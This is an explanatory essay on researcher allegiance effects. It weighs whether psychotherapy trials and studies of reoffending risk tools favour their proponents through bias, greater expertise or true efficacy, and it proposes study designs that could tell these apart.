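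Each additional point of lean towards a treatment was associated with an effect size 0.10 larger in that treatment's favour (95% interval 0.05 to 0.15). Goldberg and Tucker also found 0.10 per point in the mindfulness trials, but they used a different scale, so the exact match is partly a coincidence.

The association persists when the same people deliver both treatments, so general talent can't explain it, but skill in a particular treatment still could. A therapist with ten years of cognitive therapy and a weekend course in interpersonal therapy is not equally good at both. Falkenström and colleagues remark that, in their experience, it is hard to learn more than one therapy well. Comparing the therapists with one another wouldn't reveal this problem, because all of them might be better at the same treatment.

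To judge whether this happened, one needs to know how much practice the therapists had in each method. Researchers usually left this out:

| What the researchers reported for each treatment | Share of the 39 trials |
|---|---|
| Equal amount of therapy | 85% |
| Equal supervision | 69% |
| No information on therapists' training | 64% |
| No information on therapists' experience | 72% |

This information is missing from many of the trials where it matters most. Only about 14 trials reported therapists' training in each treatment, and in five of those the therapists had more training in the treatment the researchers preferred. About 11 reported experience, and in five of those the therapists had more experience with the preferred treatment. If the trials that didn't report these details were similar, unequal preparation would be common in crossed trials, and some of the 0.10 per point would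 reflect therapists' skill.

Researchers can also randomly assign therapists to treatments, as Lundh and colleagues note was done in a later trial of mentalization-based treatment. This evens out talent on average, but not the training that the therapists then receive, so the researchers have to report the training they provide, along with each therapist's previous training and experience in the method. Ideally, raters who don't know the outcomes would also score the therapists' competence in both groups.

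### What the therapists believe

A therapist can be competent in a treatment and still think it useless. Researchers may choose therapists who share their preference, and those therapists may deliver the comparison treatment correctly but without conviction. Patients could notice this, find the treatment less plausible and trust the therapist less. Any worse outcomes that followed would look like a difference between the two treatments.

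One of the 39 crossed trials compared CBT with Rogerian supportive therapy in 60 patients with chronic PTSD, and all the therapists were oriented towards CBT. The researchers acknowledged in their discussion that they had asked the therapists "to use methods they judged as noneffective", and that this may have favoured CBT.

Most teams paid less attention to therapists' allegiance. Falkenström and colleagues found only one trial, of two marital therapies, in which the researchers measured it. In another five, the researchers tried to recruit therapists with balanced preferences but didn't measure those preferences. In seven, they raised the issue but did nothing about it, and in 26 they didn't mention it. Precautions became rarer over time, as five of the six trials that took any appeared between 1987 and 1996.

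Falkenström and colleagues planned to test whether researchers' allegiance matters less in trials that control for therapists' allegiance. They couldn't, because the researchers in all six trials that took such precautions were neutral. In the other 32 trials they could analyse, researchers' allegiance averaged 2.1 out of a possible 3. It is worrying that the researchers with the strongest preferences took the fewest precautions, but these trials can't show whether the precautions work. Falkenström and colleagues also knew of no study at the time that had linked therapists' allegiance to patients' outcomes. This route is plausible, but the evidence for it is thinner than for the choice of comparator.

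Researchers often rely on integrity checks, but these may be too coarse to detect half-hearted delivery. Researchers reported formal adherence checks in 27 of the 39 crossed trials and found a problem in only one.

Dragioti and colleagues' results seem more encouraging. Where researchers had not assessed integrity, the odds ratio in favour of the therapy was 1.54 times as large in allegiant trials as in others (95% interval 1.01 to 2.35). Where they had, it was 0.99 times as large (0.62 to 1.56), or almost the same. These results don't establish that integrity checks remove the effect, because only nine reviews contributed to the second figure and the intervals overlap so much that the two results could easily differ by chance. Teams that check integrity are probably also more careful in other ways.

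A better safeguard is to ask therapists, before the first patient arrives, to rate how much they believe in each treatment and how skilled they think they are at it, and to say which one they expect to work best. Falkenström and colleagues propose such a questionnaire for every trial. It would cost almost nothing, and asking about belief and skill separately would help distinguish the two, which most allegiance scales combine.

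### Analysing and publishing the results

Once the data are in, a preference cannot change how well the patients did, but it can change what readers learn about their outcomes through selective analysis and publication. Any difference these practices make to the reported results is therefore bias rather than an effect of skill or true efficacy.

Most trials measure several outcomes at several times, and the researchers must choose which result to emphasise. Suppose two therapies are equally good, a trial has 50 patients in each group, and the researchers use five symptom measures whose results correlate at 0.5. If they report only the measure that looks best for their own therapy, they will find an average advantage of about 0.16. That alone would match the 0.15 or so that Dragioti and colleagues associated with an author's tie to the therapy, although few researchers would be that selective.

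Milder selective reporting is easier to document. Four of the crossed trials gave no usable figures for comparisons that were not statistically significant. This affected 14 of 27 measures. Falkenström and colleagues had to enter the missing differences as zero, which they called unfortunate because the true differences were probably not exactly zero.

Publicly registering the main outcome and the planned analysis before the trial begins allows readers to spot a switch. Dragioti and colleagues recommend this and also suggest asking a separate group of researchers to interpret the findings. Registration doesn't prevent the use of a weak comparator, however, because a team can register an unfair comparison and then carry it out as planned.

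Finally, *Improving the methodological quality of randomized clinical trials assessing psychotherapy* (2022), a set of recommendations for research on borderline personality disorder, warns that researchers with a strong allegiance may withhold results that don't meet their expectations. It also lists financial reasons to care about the outcome, including income from training courses, books and manuals.

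Selective publication produces a large effect only when many trials are missing. With two equally good therapies and 50 patients per group, half the trials will favour each therapy by chance. If proponents of one therapy publish every favourable trial and only half of the unfavourable ones, the published average will be about 0.05 in its favour. If they publish no unfavourable trials, it will be about 0.16. Registration also helps here because it leaves a public record of trials that researchers started but never reported, although someone still has to look for them.

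### How seldom researchers disclose a preference

Readers could apply many of these checks themselves if they knew what the researchers preferred, but researchers disclosed their preference in only 25 (3.2%) of the 793 allegiant trials that Dragioti and colleagues identified. The researchers listed it as a possible conflict of interest in one trial and analysed its effect in one. By contrast, they named their funding sources in 563 of the trials and disclosed some other conflict of interest in 118.

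The 3.2% figure somewhat understates how open researchers are, because a paper counted as disclosing allegiance only if it used that word or a variant of it. Researchers who wrote that they had invented the therapy, but did not call this an allegiance, would not have counted. In 405 of the trials, the raters found signs of allegiance in the paper itself, so an attentive reader could have found them too. In the other 388, the raters had to follow references to the researchers' earlier work.

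Reviews that pool trials offer a second chance to catch the problem, but reviewers have preferences of their own. Dragioti and colleagues judged that 56 of 146 meta-analyses had authors with an allegiance. In 50 of those, at least one author had also co-written an allegiant trial included in the review. Only 25 of the 146 discussed allegiance, and only six assessed its effect.

The people who measure allegiance have preferences too. The National Elf Service's *Researcher allegiance*, a commentary on the study, notes that Bruce Wampold developed the rating scale the study used. Wampold is a leading advocate of the view that all psychotherapies work through the same common factors, and that allegiance explains the apparent differences between them. He therefore has a stake in the scale's results, though this doesn't make the scale wrong.

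### The best a method can do, and which method is better

Whether a difference in skill counts as bias depends on what the trial is for. A trial of what a method can achieve at its best needs expert therapists, because results from novices would be misleading. But when a trial is meant to show which of two methods is better, using experts for only one of them biases the comparison.

Suppose that therapy A improves symptoms by 1.0 standard deviations more than no treatment when experts deliver it, and by 0.8 when ordinary therapists do. For therapy B, the figures are 1.1 and 0.8. A's inventor runs a trial with expert therapists for A and ordinary ones for B:

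| | Ordinary therapists | Expert therapists |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy A | 0.8 | **1.0** |
| Therapy B | **0.8** | 1.1 |

The trial compares the two figures in bold, and A is ahead by 0.2. If the trial also has an untreated group for comparison, the inventor can correctly report that A, at its best, achieves 1.0. But A is not better than B, because the two are equal when ordinary practitioners use them and B is ahead by 0.1 when experts do.

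The comparison is equally wrong whether the inventor neglected B because she wanted it to lose or looked hard for experts in B and found none. Likewise, the 1.0 is still a sound estimate of what A can do if enthusiasm for A led her to train its therapists very well. So the expertise explanation can be entirely correct, in that proponents' patients really do recover better, while the published comparison is still biased.

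Lundh and colleagues make a related distinction between a treatment package and a treatment model. The package is everything the therapists in a trial did with their patients, and the model is the theory of which parts of the treatment help. Randomly assigning patients supports a conclusion about the package, but to credit the model, researchers also have to rule out every other difference between the groups, including therapists' competence, the amount of therapy, supervision and the researchers' own allegiance. Lundh and colleagues applied this standard to eight trials that compared treatments for borderline personality disorder and found that most fell well short.

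Crossed trials can fail to answer either question. If the therapists know one method much better than the other, the comparison is unfair. If they have divided their training between the two, they may not deliver either as well as it can be delivered. Falkenström and colleagues therefore prefer separate teams of equally expert therapists, each committed to its own method. This also fails if the lead investigator picks a weaker team for the comparator.

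"Equally expert" can mean that both teams have had the same amount of training or that both have reached the same level of competence. Suppose therapy A takes two years to learn and therapy B takes two months. Equal training favours B, because its therapists will have mastered their method while A's are still learning, whereas equal competence favours A, because it ignores the extra 22 months of training. A health service that can fund only two months of training per therapist needs a comparison based on equal training, and a patient choosing between two established specialists needs one based on equal competence.

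## Which studies can tell the explanations apart

In an ordinary trial, the researchers who prefer a therapy also tend to know it best, and they may prefer it because it works. Allegiance, expertise and the therapy's own effectiveness therefore all predict that the preferred therapy will do better. A study can tell these explanations apart only if it separates the three factors, for example by comparing therapies that work equally well or by training all the therapists to the same standard.

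### Therapies that work equally well

If two treatments are equally effective, researchers cannot have come to prefer one because it works better. Munder and colleagues used this reasoning in 2012 to test the true-efficacy explanation. They collected 20 studies that compared one trauma-focused therapy for PTSD with another, on the assumption that these therapies are equally effective. The results varied little across the studies' 29 comparisons, which fits that assumption.

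Allegiance explained 12% of the variance in these trials' results, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. If true efficacy were the whole explanation, allegiance should have predicted nothing, because the treatments were nearly equal in efficacy. The average correlation across psychotherapy research is 0.26, so the association was not noticeably weaker in these trials. The 0.35 estimate is imprecise, though. Treating the 29 comparisons as independent gives a rough 95% interval from about zero to 0.63.

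The 12% is also a share of a small spread in results. With 30 patients in each group, differences between equally good therapies would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.26. If the actual spread was about that size, trials with allegiance one standard deviation stronger would have favoured the preferred therapy by about 0.09 more.

Supporters of the true-efficacy explanation could reply that therapies can be equally good on average without being equally good for everyone. One might suit combat veterans and another survivors of rape, and researchers might prefer whichever worked for the patients they usually see. But large differences of this kind would have made the results vary more than they did.

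A more serious problem is that Munder's team rated allegiance from the trial reports, which researchers may have written after seeing the results. If one of two equally good therapies did better by chance, the researchers' praise for it would look like allegiance. Berman's 1985 check found no sign of this bias, but it covered a different set of therapies.

In *Does Researcher Allegiance Bias Outcomes in Psychotherapy Research?*, Zimmerman and Marcus (2024) identified 19 pairs of studies in which two teams with opposite allegiances had compared the same two therapies for the same disorder. They counted a pair as evidence of bias if one team concluded that its own therapy was superior, and the other concluded either that *its* own therapy was superior or that the two were equivalent. Ten pairs met this criterion. They concluded that allegiance biases are "ubiquitous", though not inevitable.

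Some pairs would fit the pattern by chance. Suppose allegiance made no difference, so that each verdict was as likely from one team in a pair as from the other. Chance fits would be most common if the three possible verdicts (A is better, B is better, they are equivalent) were equally likely. Both teams would then avoid favouring the rival therapy in 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9, of pairs. In 1/9 of pairs both would report equivalence, which doesn't count, so 3/9 would fit. The expected share can't exceed a third even if one therapy really is better. At that rate, about six of the 19 pairs would fit, and ten or more would do so about 6% of the time. If most trials find the two therapies equivalent, the expected number is lower and ten fitting pairs are less likely to occur by chance.

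In *Allegiance Association or Bias?*, the dissertation behind the paper, Zimmerman (2021) rated seven of the pairs as strong matches and 12 as weak ones. The bias pattern appeared in five of the seven strong matches and, by subtraction, in five of the 12 weak ones. If unnoticed differences between the paired studies had caused the pattern, it should have been more common in the weak matches. It was more common in the strong ones, though the numbers are too small to rely on heavily. Zimmerman also rated allegiance by searching the web, so a flattering introduction in the trial report had less influence on the rating.

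These results count against true efficacy as the whole explanation. They don't count against expertise, because skilled proponents on each side would also win with their own method. The table shows what would happen if only one cause operated in a pair of trials and was worth 0.20:

| Only cause | A's lead when A's proponents run the trial | A's lead when B's proponents run the trial |
|---|---|---|
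| True efficacy (A is better) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Bias towards one's own therapy | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| Greater skill in one's own therapy | 0.20 | −0.20 |

The rows for bias and skill are identical. In the notation used earlier, and ignoring chance, A's lead is *E* + *S* + *B* in its proponents' trial. If the other side's skill and bias are equally strong, it is *E* − *S* − *B* in theirs. So:

*E* = (first lead + second lead) ÷ 2

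*S* + *B* = (first lead − second lead) ÷ 2

Suppose A leads by 0.30 in the first trial and trails by 0.10 in the second. Then *E* is 0.10 and *S* + *B* is 0.20. More pairs of trials would make both figures more precise but would never show how much of the 0.20 is skill.

The 2012 study has the same gap. Munder's team concluded that allegiance is a causal factor and threatens the validity of comparative trials, citing other evidence that researchers' preferences bias results. Their own data suggest that something about the researchers matters besides their ability to recognize the better treatment. But that could be expertise, since experts in each trauma therapy might have delivered their own version better.

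The paired studies favour bias somewhat in one respect, because the count of ten is based on the teams' conclusions, and researchers can tilt a conclusion without changing the data. If two teams found similar effect sizes but each concluded that its own therapy was better, the disagreement would come from interpretation, because a difference in skill would also have made the effect sizes differ.

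True efficacy still explains some results. Zimmerman found that it was the best explanation for a minority of the pairs. In some individual trials, a therapy also did worse than its rival even though its own proponents ran the trial. In one bulimia trial, the lead researchers had developed the psychoanalytic treatment and tested it at a clinic that specialised in psychoanalytic therapy, yet a form of CBT did better. Neither the researchers' preference nor the clinic's expertise can easily account for that result.

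### Sites with different allegiances

Separate trials differ in many ways besides allegiance. A trial with several sites removes some of these differences because all the sites follow the same protocol and use the same measures. If investigators at one site favour treatment A and those at another favour B, researchers can subtract A's advantage over B at the second site from its advantage at the first. True efficacy cancels out, so this difference, called a site-by-treatment interaction, reflects the effects of skill and bias.

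Wilson and colleagues used this design in a binge eating trial that compared interpersonal therapy, guided self-help and a weight-loss programme. They found no such interaction and concluded that allegiance bias "does not necessarily occur" in well-controlled trials with appropriate training for therapists.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the common protocol limited what a biased investigator could do, and the training limited differences in skill. Because the trial used both, its result fits bias and skill equally well as the usual cause of the allegiance association.

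Wilson's team also found no differences between individual therapists on any measure, in either interpersonal therapy or guided self-help. The training may have made the therapists very similar, or these treatments may not depend much on who delivers them. In guided self-help, for instance, patients do much of the work on their own. Either way, therapists' skill had little chance to affect the comparison.

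An interaction is also hard to detect. With patients split evenly between two sites, the standard error of the difference between the sites' treatment effects is twice that of the overall treatment effect, so a trial would need four times as many patients to measure the interaction as precisely as the main result. A moderate effect of allegiance could therefore go unnoticed in a trial large enough to compare the treatments.

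The trial is more informative about true efficacy. At the two-year follow-up, interpersonal therapy and guided self-help both had significantly better results than the weight-loss programme. The investigators held different allegiances and the sites did not differ, so allegiance is unlikely to explain that advantage.

A trial can also give each treatment its own advocates. Maddox and Berle recommend the example of Sloan and colleagues, who compared cognitive processing therapy with written exposure therapy in 2018 and had established experts in each treatment supervise the therapists delivering it. This makes the comparison fairer, but it balances the proponents' skill along with their preferences, so it cannot show whether skill or preference would have distorted an unbalanced trial.

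The depression trial at Pennsylvania and Vanderbilt was nearly the reverse of Wilson's. Its site leaders had similar views of cognitive therapy but its therapists differed in experience, and the sites did get different results. Together, the two trials somewhat favour expertise over allegiance. But they involved different disorders and treatments, and the depression trial's sites also differed in their patients.

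Researchers can rule out skill in delivering a treatment as an explanation by giving everyone the same finished data. *158 scientists used the same data, but their politics predicted the results* (Dolan, 2026) describes such a study from outside psychotherapy, in which teams of researchers tested the same hypothesis about how immigration affects public support for social programmes. Before they began, the researchers said whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed, and the teams' conclusions tended to agree with those opinions. Since every team had the same data, the differences must have arisen in the analysis.

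This is good evidence that researchers' preferences can be associated with different analyses of identical data. It doesn't show how much this matters in therapy trials, where researchers often have fewer ways to analyse the results and may have registered a plan in advance. The researchers' opinions were also not randomly assigned, so teams with different politics may have differed in their methods or training too.

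### Rating allegiance and quality in the same studies

Another option is to rate existing trials for both the researchers' allegiance and how well they delivered the treatments, and see which rating predicts the results. Schünemann and colleagues had the data to attempt this, since they rated both in 50 studies of humanistic therapy. Allegiance mattered in two of the five outcome comparisons, and "bona fide" status in one.

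The two measures overlapped most clearly on interpersonal problems, an outcome that only nine studies reported:

| How the nine studies were divided | Lead of the rival therapies |
|---|---|
| Researchers leaned against the humanistic therapy | 0.50 |
| No such leaning, or unclear | −0.02 |
| Humanistic therapy not bona fide, or unclear | 0.60 |
| Humanistic therapy bona fide | 0.03 |

Schünemann's team tested researchers' preferences and poor treatments one at a time, and each appeared to have a large effect. Because the two tended to occur together, splitting the studies by either factor may have grouped many of them the same way. One cause could then appear as two findings. A joint analysis would estimate the effect of each factor with the other held constant, but nine studies are far too few for one.

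More studies reported symptoms, 47 at the end of treatment and 30 at follow-up, and they allow a rough check. If poor treatment were the only cause, dividing the studies by allegiance could not produce a bigger gap than dividing them by treatment quality. The gap averaged about 0.20 for allegiance and about 0.14 for quality. That slightly favours allegiance as a cause in its own right, but each gap had a standard error of more than 0.10, so the difference of 0.06 means little.

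The adherence results do not support the expertise explanation. Whether the humanistic therapists met the adherence criterion made almost no difference to symptoms. For interpersonal problems, the rival therapies did better in studies where their own therapists failed the criterion, which Schünemann's team called "somewhat contradictory". However, a study could meet the criterion by describing the treatment in detail and reporting that outside raters had checked adherence, even if it left out what the raters found. The criterion may therefore measure how thoroughly researchers reported their methods more than how skilled their therapists were.

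These data also show how unstable "variance explained" can be. Allegiance accounted for 7% of the variation between studies in symptoms at the end of treatment and 71% at follow-up, although the gap in effect size was nearly the same both times. The percentage probably jumped because results varied less between studies at follow-up. The jump doesn't show that allegiance had become ten times as important, and the difference between these figures and the 12% from the trauma trials is also weak evidence about how much allegiance matters.

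Even a joint analysis of many more studies could show only that treatment quality mediates the association with allegiance, not whether researchers had weakened the humanistic treatment *because* they wanted the other one to win. Any weak comparator leaves the same ambiguity.

Maddox and Berle's review of 17 trials of cognitive processing therapy found an association with allegiance close to the one in the 2012 trauma study, although only the trauma study's was statistically significant. Given the uncertainty they report, their slope of 0.07 per point is equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.28, compared with 0.35 in the trauma trials and 0.26 across psychotherapy. If the true correlation is 0.26, a review of 17 trials has only about a one-in-six chance of finding it statistically significant.

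Maddox and Berle suggest that cognitive processing therapy may be better protected because it is structured and follows a manual. They note that only two of the 20 studies in the trauma review included it. Their suggestion could be right, but there is hardly any difference between the two correlations for it to explain.

Their review can't separate belief from skill either. Most of the points on their scale came from the items on authorship, supervision and training, so trials that scored high for advocacy often scored high for preparation too. In one check, they dropped the items on advocating or developing a treatment and on having an expert supervisor, and the association was still not significant. It would have been more useful to enter the belief items and the training items as separate predictors, but with so few trials, that analysis would probably have found no significant effect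 of either.

### Crossing belief with skill

To separate the effects of belief and skill, researchers need to study teams that have one without the other. Some teams would have expert therapists but no preference about which therapy does better, while others would strongly favor one therapy but have therapists with only basic training. Adding the more familiar combinations, teams with both and teams with neither, gives a two-by-two design.

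Such a trial could recruit some research teams that strongly believe in therapy A and some that have no preference between A and B. The organisers would randomly give half the teams of each kind therapists with expert training in A, and the other half therapists with basic training in it. Every team's B therapists would have basic training, so a team could not create a difference in skill by neglecting B. Each team would randomly assign its patients to A or B, then analyse and report its results as it normally would.

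Suppose that A's proponents usually report an advantage of 0.30. The explanations predict these leads for A:

| Explanation | Low belief, low skill | Low belief, high skill | High belief, low skill | High belief, high skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Expertise | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| True efficacy | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| All three equally | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

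An ordinary trial by a therapy's proponents combines high belief with high skill, so every explanation predicts the same result. Trials by neutral experts or enthusiastic beginners are more informative, because the bias and expertise explanations make opposite predictions about them. Trials by neutral teams with basic training show how much of the advantage comes from the therapy itself.

The results might not match any row. A's lead could be close to zero except where belief and skill are both high, which would suggest that expert technique works only when the people using it believe in it. It would then make no sense to divide the advantage between belief and skill.

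Belief may also help patients directly, through the therapists' enthusiasm. To distinguish this from distorted reporting, the organisers could have outsiders who do not know what each team believed rate the patients' symptoms and analyse the raw data. If the lead reported by enthusiastic beginners disappeared in the outsiders' analysis, it would have come from the team's measurement, analysis or reporting. If it remained, the patients who received A did do better than those who received B, though perhaps only because the therapists had delivered B without conviction.

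Researchers can easily assign training at random, but not belief in a therapy. Enthusiasts may learn A faster than neutral therapists who take the same course, so researchers would have to measure competence after the training and before the first patient. They might instead try to create a preference, as experimenters have done with forensic experts, but it may be weaker than one built up over a career.

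The greatest obstacle is the number of patients the trial would need. An 80% chance of detecting a belief effect of 0.20 would require about 390 patients in each of eight groups (A and B under each of the four combinations), or about 3,100 in all. Detecting an effect of 0.10 would require about 12,500. These figures ignore differences between teams and between therapists, which would increase the number needed. By comparison, the 20 trials of cognitive processing therapy that Maddox and Berle reviewed had 3,036 participants in total, and the largest had 916.

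A cheaper approach is to measure belief and skill separately in ordinary trials and pool the results. Falkenström and colleagues proposed asking therapists about both. *The Process-Outcome Mindfulness Effects in Trainees (PrOMET) study*, a published trial protocol, describes a similar plan. Trainee therapists will begin sessions with either a mindfulness exercise or progressive muscle relaxation, or will give the usual treatment alone. The researchers will measure both the trainees' allegiance to each technique and their experience with it. They acknowledge that their sample is too small to control fully for allegiance. Because all the therapists are trainees, the trial will also reveal little about the results of experts who lack belief in a technique.

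Pooling would work best if trials deliberately recruited people with unusual combinations of belief and skill. If belief and skill were correlated at 0.8 across trials, estimating their separate effects would take about 2.8 times as many trials as if they were uncorrelated. A few trials with neutral experts could therefore be more useful than many additional trials by a therapy's proponents.

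## When the proponent is scoring a test

Research on psychological tests can hold more constant than a therapy trial can, because a hundred psychologists can score the same case file, while two therapists cannot treat the same patient from the same starting point. As with therapies, the people who invent a test know it best and often study it themselves. Their studies tend to report better results than other people's, which could reflect allegiance or expertise.

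### Predicting who will reoffend

Much of the evidence concerns tests that predict whether an offender will commit another crime. According to In-Mind's *Risk assessment tools and criminal reoffending*, professionals use these tests in at least 44 countries, sometimes to help decide whether someone should go into long-term psychiatric care.

In *actuarial* risk assessment, an evaluator scores a fixed list of items that earlier research has linked to reoffending, then adds up the points. A table shows how often past offenders with that total reoffended. The Static-99, for example, has ten items and estimates the risk of a new sexual offence. Researchers check such a tool by scoring a group of offenders and comparing the scores with later criminal records. The tool's *predictive validity* is how well its scores predict who reoffends.

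Blair, Marcus and Boccaccini (2008), in *Is There an Allegiance Effect for Assessment Instruments?*, pooled studies of the Static-99, the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) and the Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide (SORAG). Overall, scores correlated with reoffending at 0.31. The correlation was 0.37 (95% interval 0.33 to 0.41) in studies by the tools' developers and 0.28 (0.26 to 0.31) in studies by independent researchers.

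Suppose that 100 of 200 offenders reoffend, and a tool labels the higher-scoring half "high risk". With a correlation of 0.37, as in the developers' studies, it classifies 137 of the 200 correctly. With 0.28, as in the independent studies, it classifies 128 correctly. Coin flips would get about 100. The tools do better than chance in both sets of studies, but the improvement over chance is about a quarter smaller in the independent ones.

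Developers choose the items that predict best in their first sample, so a tool usually looks better there than in any later sample. This could be an innocent explanation for proponents' better results, but Blair and colleagues found that the gap remained significant without the initial validation studies. No other feature of the studies' design or samples made a significant difference.

The true-efficacy explanation also explains less here than in therapy research. Proponents of a therapy may have picked the better of two treatments, whereas these developers and independent researchers were testing the same tools. But a tool can work better in some settings than in others, and developers may test theirs mainly on the kind of offender they built it for.

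The pattern extends beyond these three tools. Across 74 studies of nine widely used risk tools, the diagnostic odds ratio was 6.22 when a tool's designer was among the study's authors and 3.08 when none was. This ratio is the odds that the tool had rated a later reoffender as moderate or high risk, divided by the same odds for someone who did not reoffend. The practical difference is smaller than this twofold gap suggests. If a tool flags half of the people who do not reoffend, a ratio of 6.22 means it flags 86% of reoffenders, and a ratio of 3.08 means it flags 75%. The designers' figure comes from at most a dozen samples, and the gap was much less clear when moderate-risk offenders were counted as low risk.

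A later review of 36 studies, *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022), also found that accuracy was typically higher when a tool's developers were co-authors. Accuracy was typically higher in small samples too, and the two features can overlap. For the Static-99, the highest accuracy came from a small study involving its developers.

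Sometimes there are no independent studies to compare with. Fazel and colleagues found that two of the 11 tools they reviewed had been validated only by their developers. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* describes a similar problem with the TRAP-18, a commercial tool whose lead developer is an author of most of its validation studies and may receive royalties. The review treats such involvement both as a sign of specialised expertise and as a possible source of inflated results.

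Reviewers can also have developed one of the tools they compare. In their review, Fazel and colleagues contrast the sentencing tools with OxRec, which they count among the "better quality tools". Fazel was the first author of the study that developed OxRec and tested it externally. In that test, a randomly chosen reoffender had a 76% chance of scoring higher on OxRec than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. For the sentencing tools, the figure ranged from 57% to 75% in large independent studies. OxRec may well be better, but Fazel and colleagues are comparing a developer's result with independent ones, a kind of comparison they warn about in the same review.

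### What developers may do better

In *Allegiance Effects in Assessment*, a reply to Blair and colleagues, Lilienfeld and Jones (2008) objected to the word "allegiance" because it implies a bias that nobody had demonstrated, and suggested "investigator effect" instead. Developers may get better information from the people they assess, code it more accurately, and design studies that rule out subtle confounds. Because they want their test to succeed, they may also work harder to stop raters' standards from drifting over time, in which case their preference would improve the study.

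More accurate coding in the developers' studies could produce part of the gap. As with the ratings of therapists' competence, the measured correlation shrinks with the square root of the scores' reliability. In the studies that Fazel and colleagues reviewed, reliability between raters mostly ranged from 0.70 to 0.90. If developers' raters reach 0.90 and independent researchers' raters reach 0.70, a tool that correlates with reoffending at 0.37 in the developers' studies would correlate at 0.37 × √(0.70 ÷ 0.90), or about 0.33, in the others. Better coding would then explain 0.04 of the 0.09 gap. For it to explain the whole gap, the independent raters' reliability would have to be as low as 0.52.

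That example favors the expertise explanation, because it puts developers at the top of the range and everyone else at the bottom. Across the nine tools, neither the raters' reliability nor their training accounted for the developers' better results. But this is weak evidence against the expertise explanation, because only about half of the samples had a reliability figure and only about a third had any report of training.

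Measuring how accurately a test predicts reoffending also depends on knowing who reoffended. In *Sources of Variability in Estimates of Predictive Validity*, Andrews, Bonta and colleagues (2011) studied the Level of Service tools, which several of them had developed. The average correlation with reoffending rose from the 0.20s to the 0.40s as follow-up grew longer and investigators' allegiance to the tools grew stronger. They argued that people with an allegiance to a tool are likely to make sure staff score it properly, the agency supports its use, and the records of reoffending are accurate.

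This expertise explanation comes from people with a financial interest in it. The paper discloses that two of its authors and the estate of a third receive royalties on the tools. Their argument could still be right, and one of their results gives it some support. When Andrews and colleagues controlled for whether a study was Canadian, the association with allegiance was no longer significant.

Record-keeping might be the reason. Fazel and colleagues note that most American studies could search only one state's records, so someone who reoffended in another state would count as a success. That would lower a tool's apparent validity however well the raters had scored it. But the tools' developers work in Canada, and many of the allegiant studies were probably Canadian. Controlling for country may therefore have removed part of the allegiance effect, whether that effect came from skill or bias.

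### What preference may add

Lilienfeld and Jones also list three ways a preference could improve the published results without improving the test. The first is that developers may leave disappointing studies unpublished. Lilienfeld and Jones cite evidence that published studies report effects about a third larger than unpublished ones, and 0.37 is also about a third larger than 0.28.

The match is misleading because developers have published only some of their studies. Suppose they published half, and the correlations in those were a third larger than in the unpublished half. The average across all their studies would be about 0.32. That would halve the gap, but only if independent researchers had published all their studies, which is unlikely.

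Harris, Rice and Quinsey, who helped develop the VRAG and SORAG, re-analysed the research on those tools in 2010. They added unpublished studies, removed overlapping samples and found similar accuracy in developers' and independent studies. One would expect this if selective publication had caused the gap. But they also used a different measure of accuracy and reported no statistical test, so it isn't clear which change mattered.

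Developers may also report only some of the outcomes they measured. Lilienfeld and Jones cite a study of medical trials in which about 20% of outcomes went unreported, and these were about twice as likely to be statistically non-significant as significant. Among researchers who insisted they had reported everything, 32% had described at least one outcome in their methods that was missing from their results. Nobody had made a similar count for psychological tests.

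Flexible analysis is harder to detect. Researchers must decide which outliers to drop, how to fill in missing data and whether to report subgroups separately, and they can make each decision in good faith while leaning towards the result they expect. Lilienfeld and Jones add that researchers tend to recheck their data when a result disappoints them but not otherwise. Each correction makes the data more accurate, but the errors that favour the test remain.

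One way to locate the cause is to check whether the gap between proponents' results and other researchers' results is larger for tests that leave more to judgment. If it is, something happens while people administer, score or interpret the test. If it isn't, the cause more likely lies in analysis or reporting. This check would not separate bias from expertise, though, because more room for judgment gives a biased rater more freedom and also gives a skilled rater more chance to do better than a novice.

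Four of the nine risk tools leave the overall rating to the evaluator's judgment, and the other five are actuarial. The designers' odds ratio was 1.7 times that of independent researchers for the judgment-based tools and 2.1 times for the actuarial ones. Both estimates are very imprecise, so this is only a rough check, but there is no sign that the gap is larger when evaluators have more room for judgment.

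### Experts who thought they had a client

A 2013 experiment by Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues comes closer to separating preference from skill. In American courts, both sides can hire experts to assess an offender, and the prosecution's experts often give higher risk scores. That difference alone proves little, because lawyers deliberately look for experts who are likely to support their case, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains.

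So Murrie's team assigned the experts to sides themselves. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, they offered 118 experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists a two-day workshop on risk tools, in return for paid work on what they said was a large batch of real cases. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that 108 of them came back three weeks later and met a lawyer for about 15 minutes. He told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. They then scored three or four files at $100 each, without knowing that everyone had the same files. The researchers discarded the data from four experts who guessed the truth.

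The experts used two tools. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) requires judgments about personality, such as whether someone is "glib" or "superficially charming", while the Static-99R, a revision of the Static-99, is more structured. Most of the results below come from Pacific Standard, and the significance tests for the Static-99R come from RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013).

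| | PCL-R | Static-99R |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution experts' average lead | About 3 points on each of the three main files | Smaller, and significant on one file of four |
| Prosecution–defence pairs with a large gap in the expected direction | 29% (more than 6 points) | 18–20% (more than two standard errors) |

Evaluators commonly treat a PCL-R score of 30 or more as a sign that someone is dangerous, so a few points can matter. In *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, Neal (2016) puts the largest difference between the two groups at *d* = 0.85.

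The prosecution's expert scored more than 6 points higher in 29% of pairs. If scores follow a bell curve, that share and the average lead of 3 points imply that the experts also disagreed a good deal for reasons other than side. That disagreement alone would produce such a gap in about 13% of pairs, so taking a side roughly doubled the share, and the experts' ordinary inconsistency accounts for much of the rest. Boccaccini gave a lower baseline, telling Pacific Standard that normal variation should produce such a gap in fewer than 3% of pairs, which would suggest that taking a side made it ten times as common.

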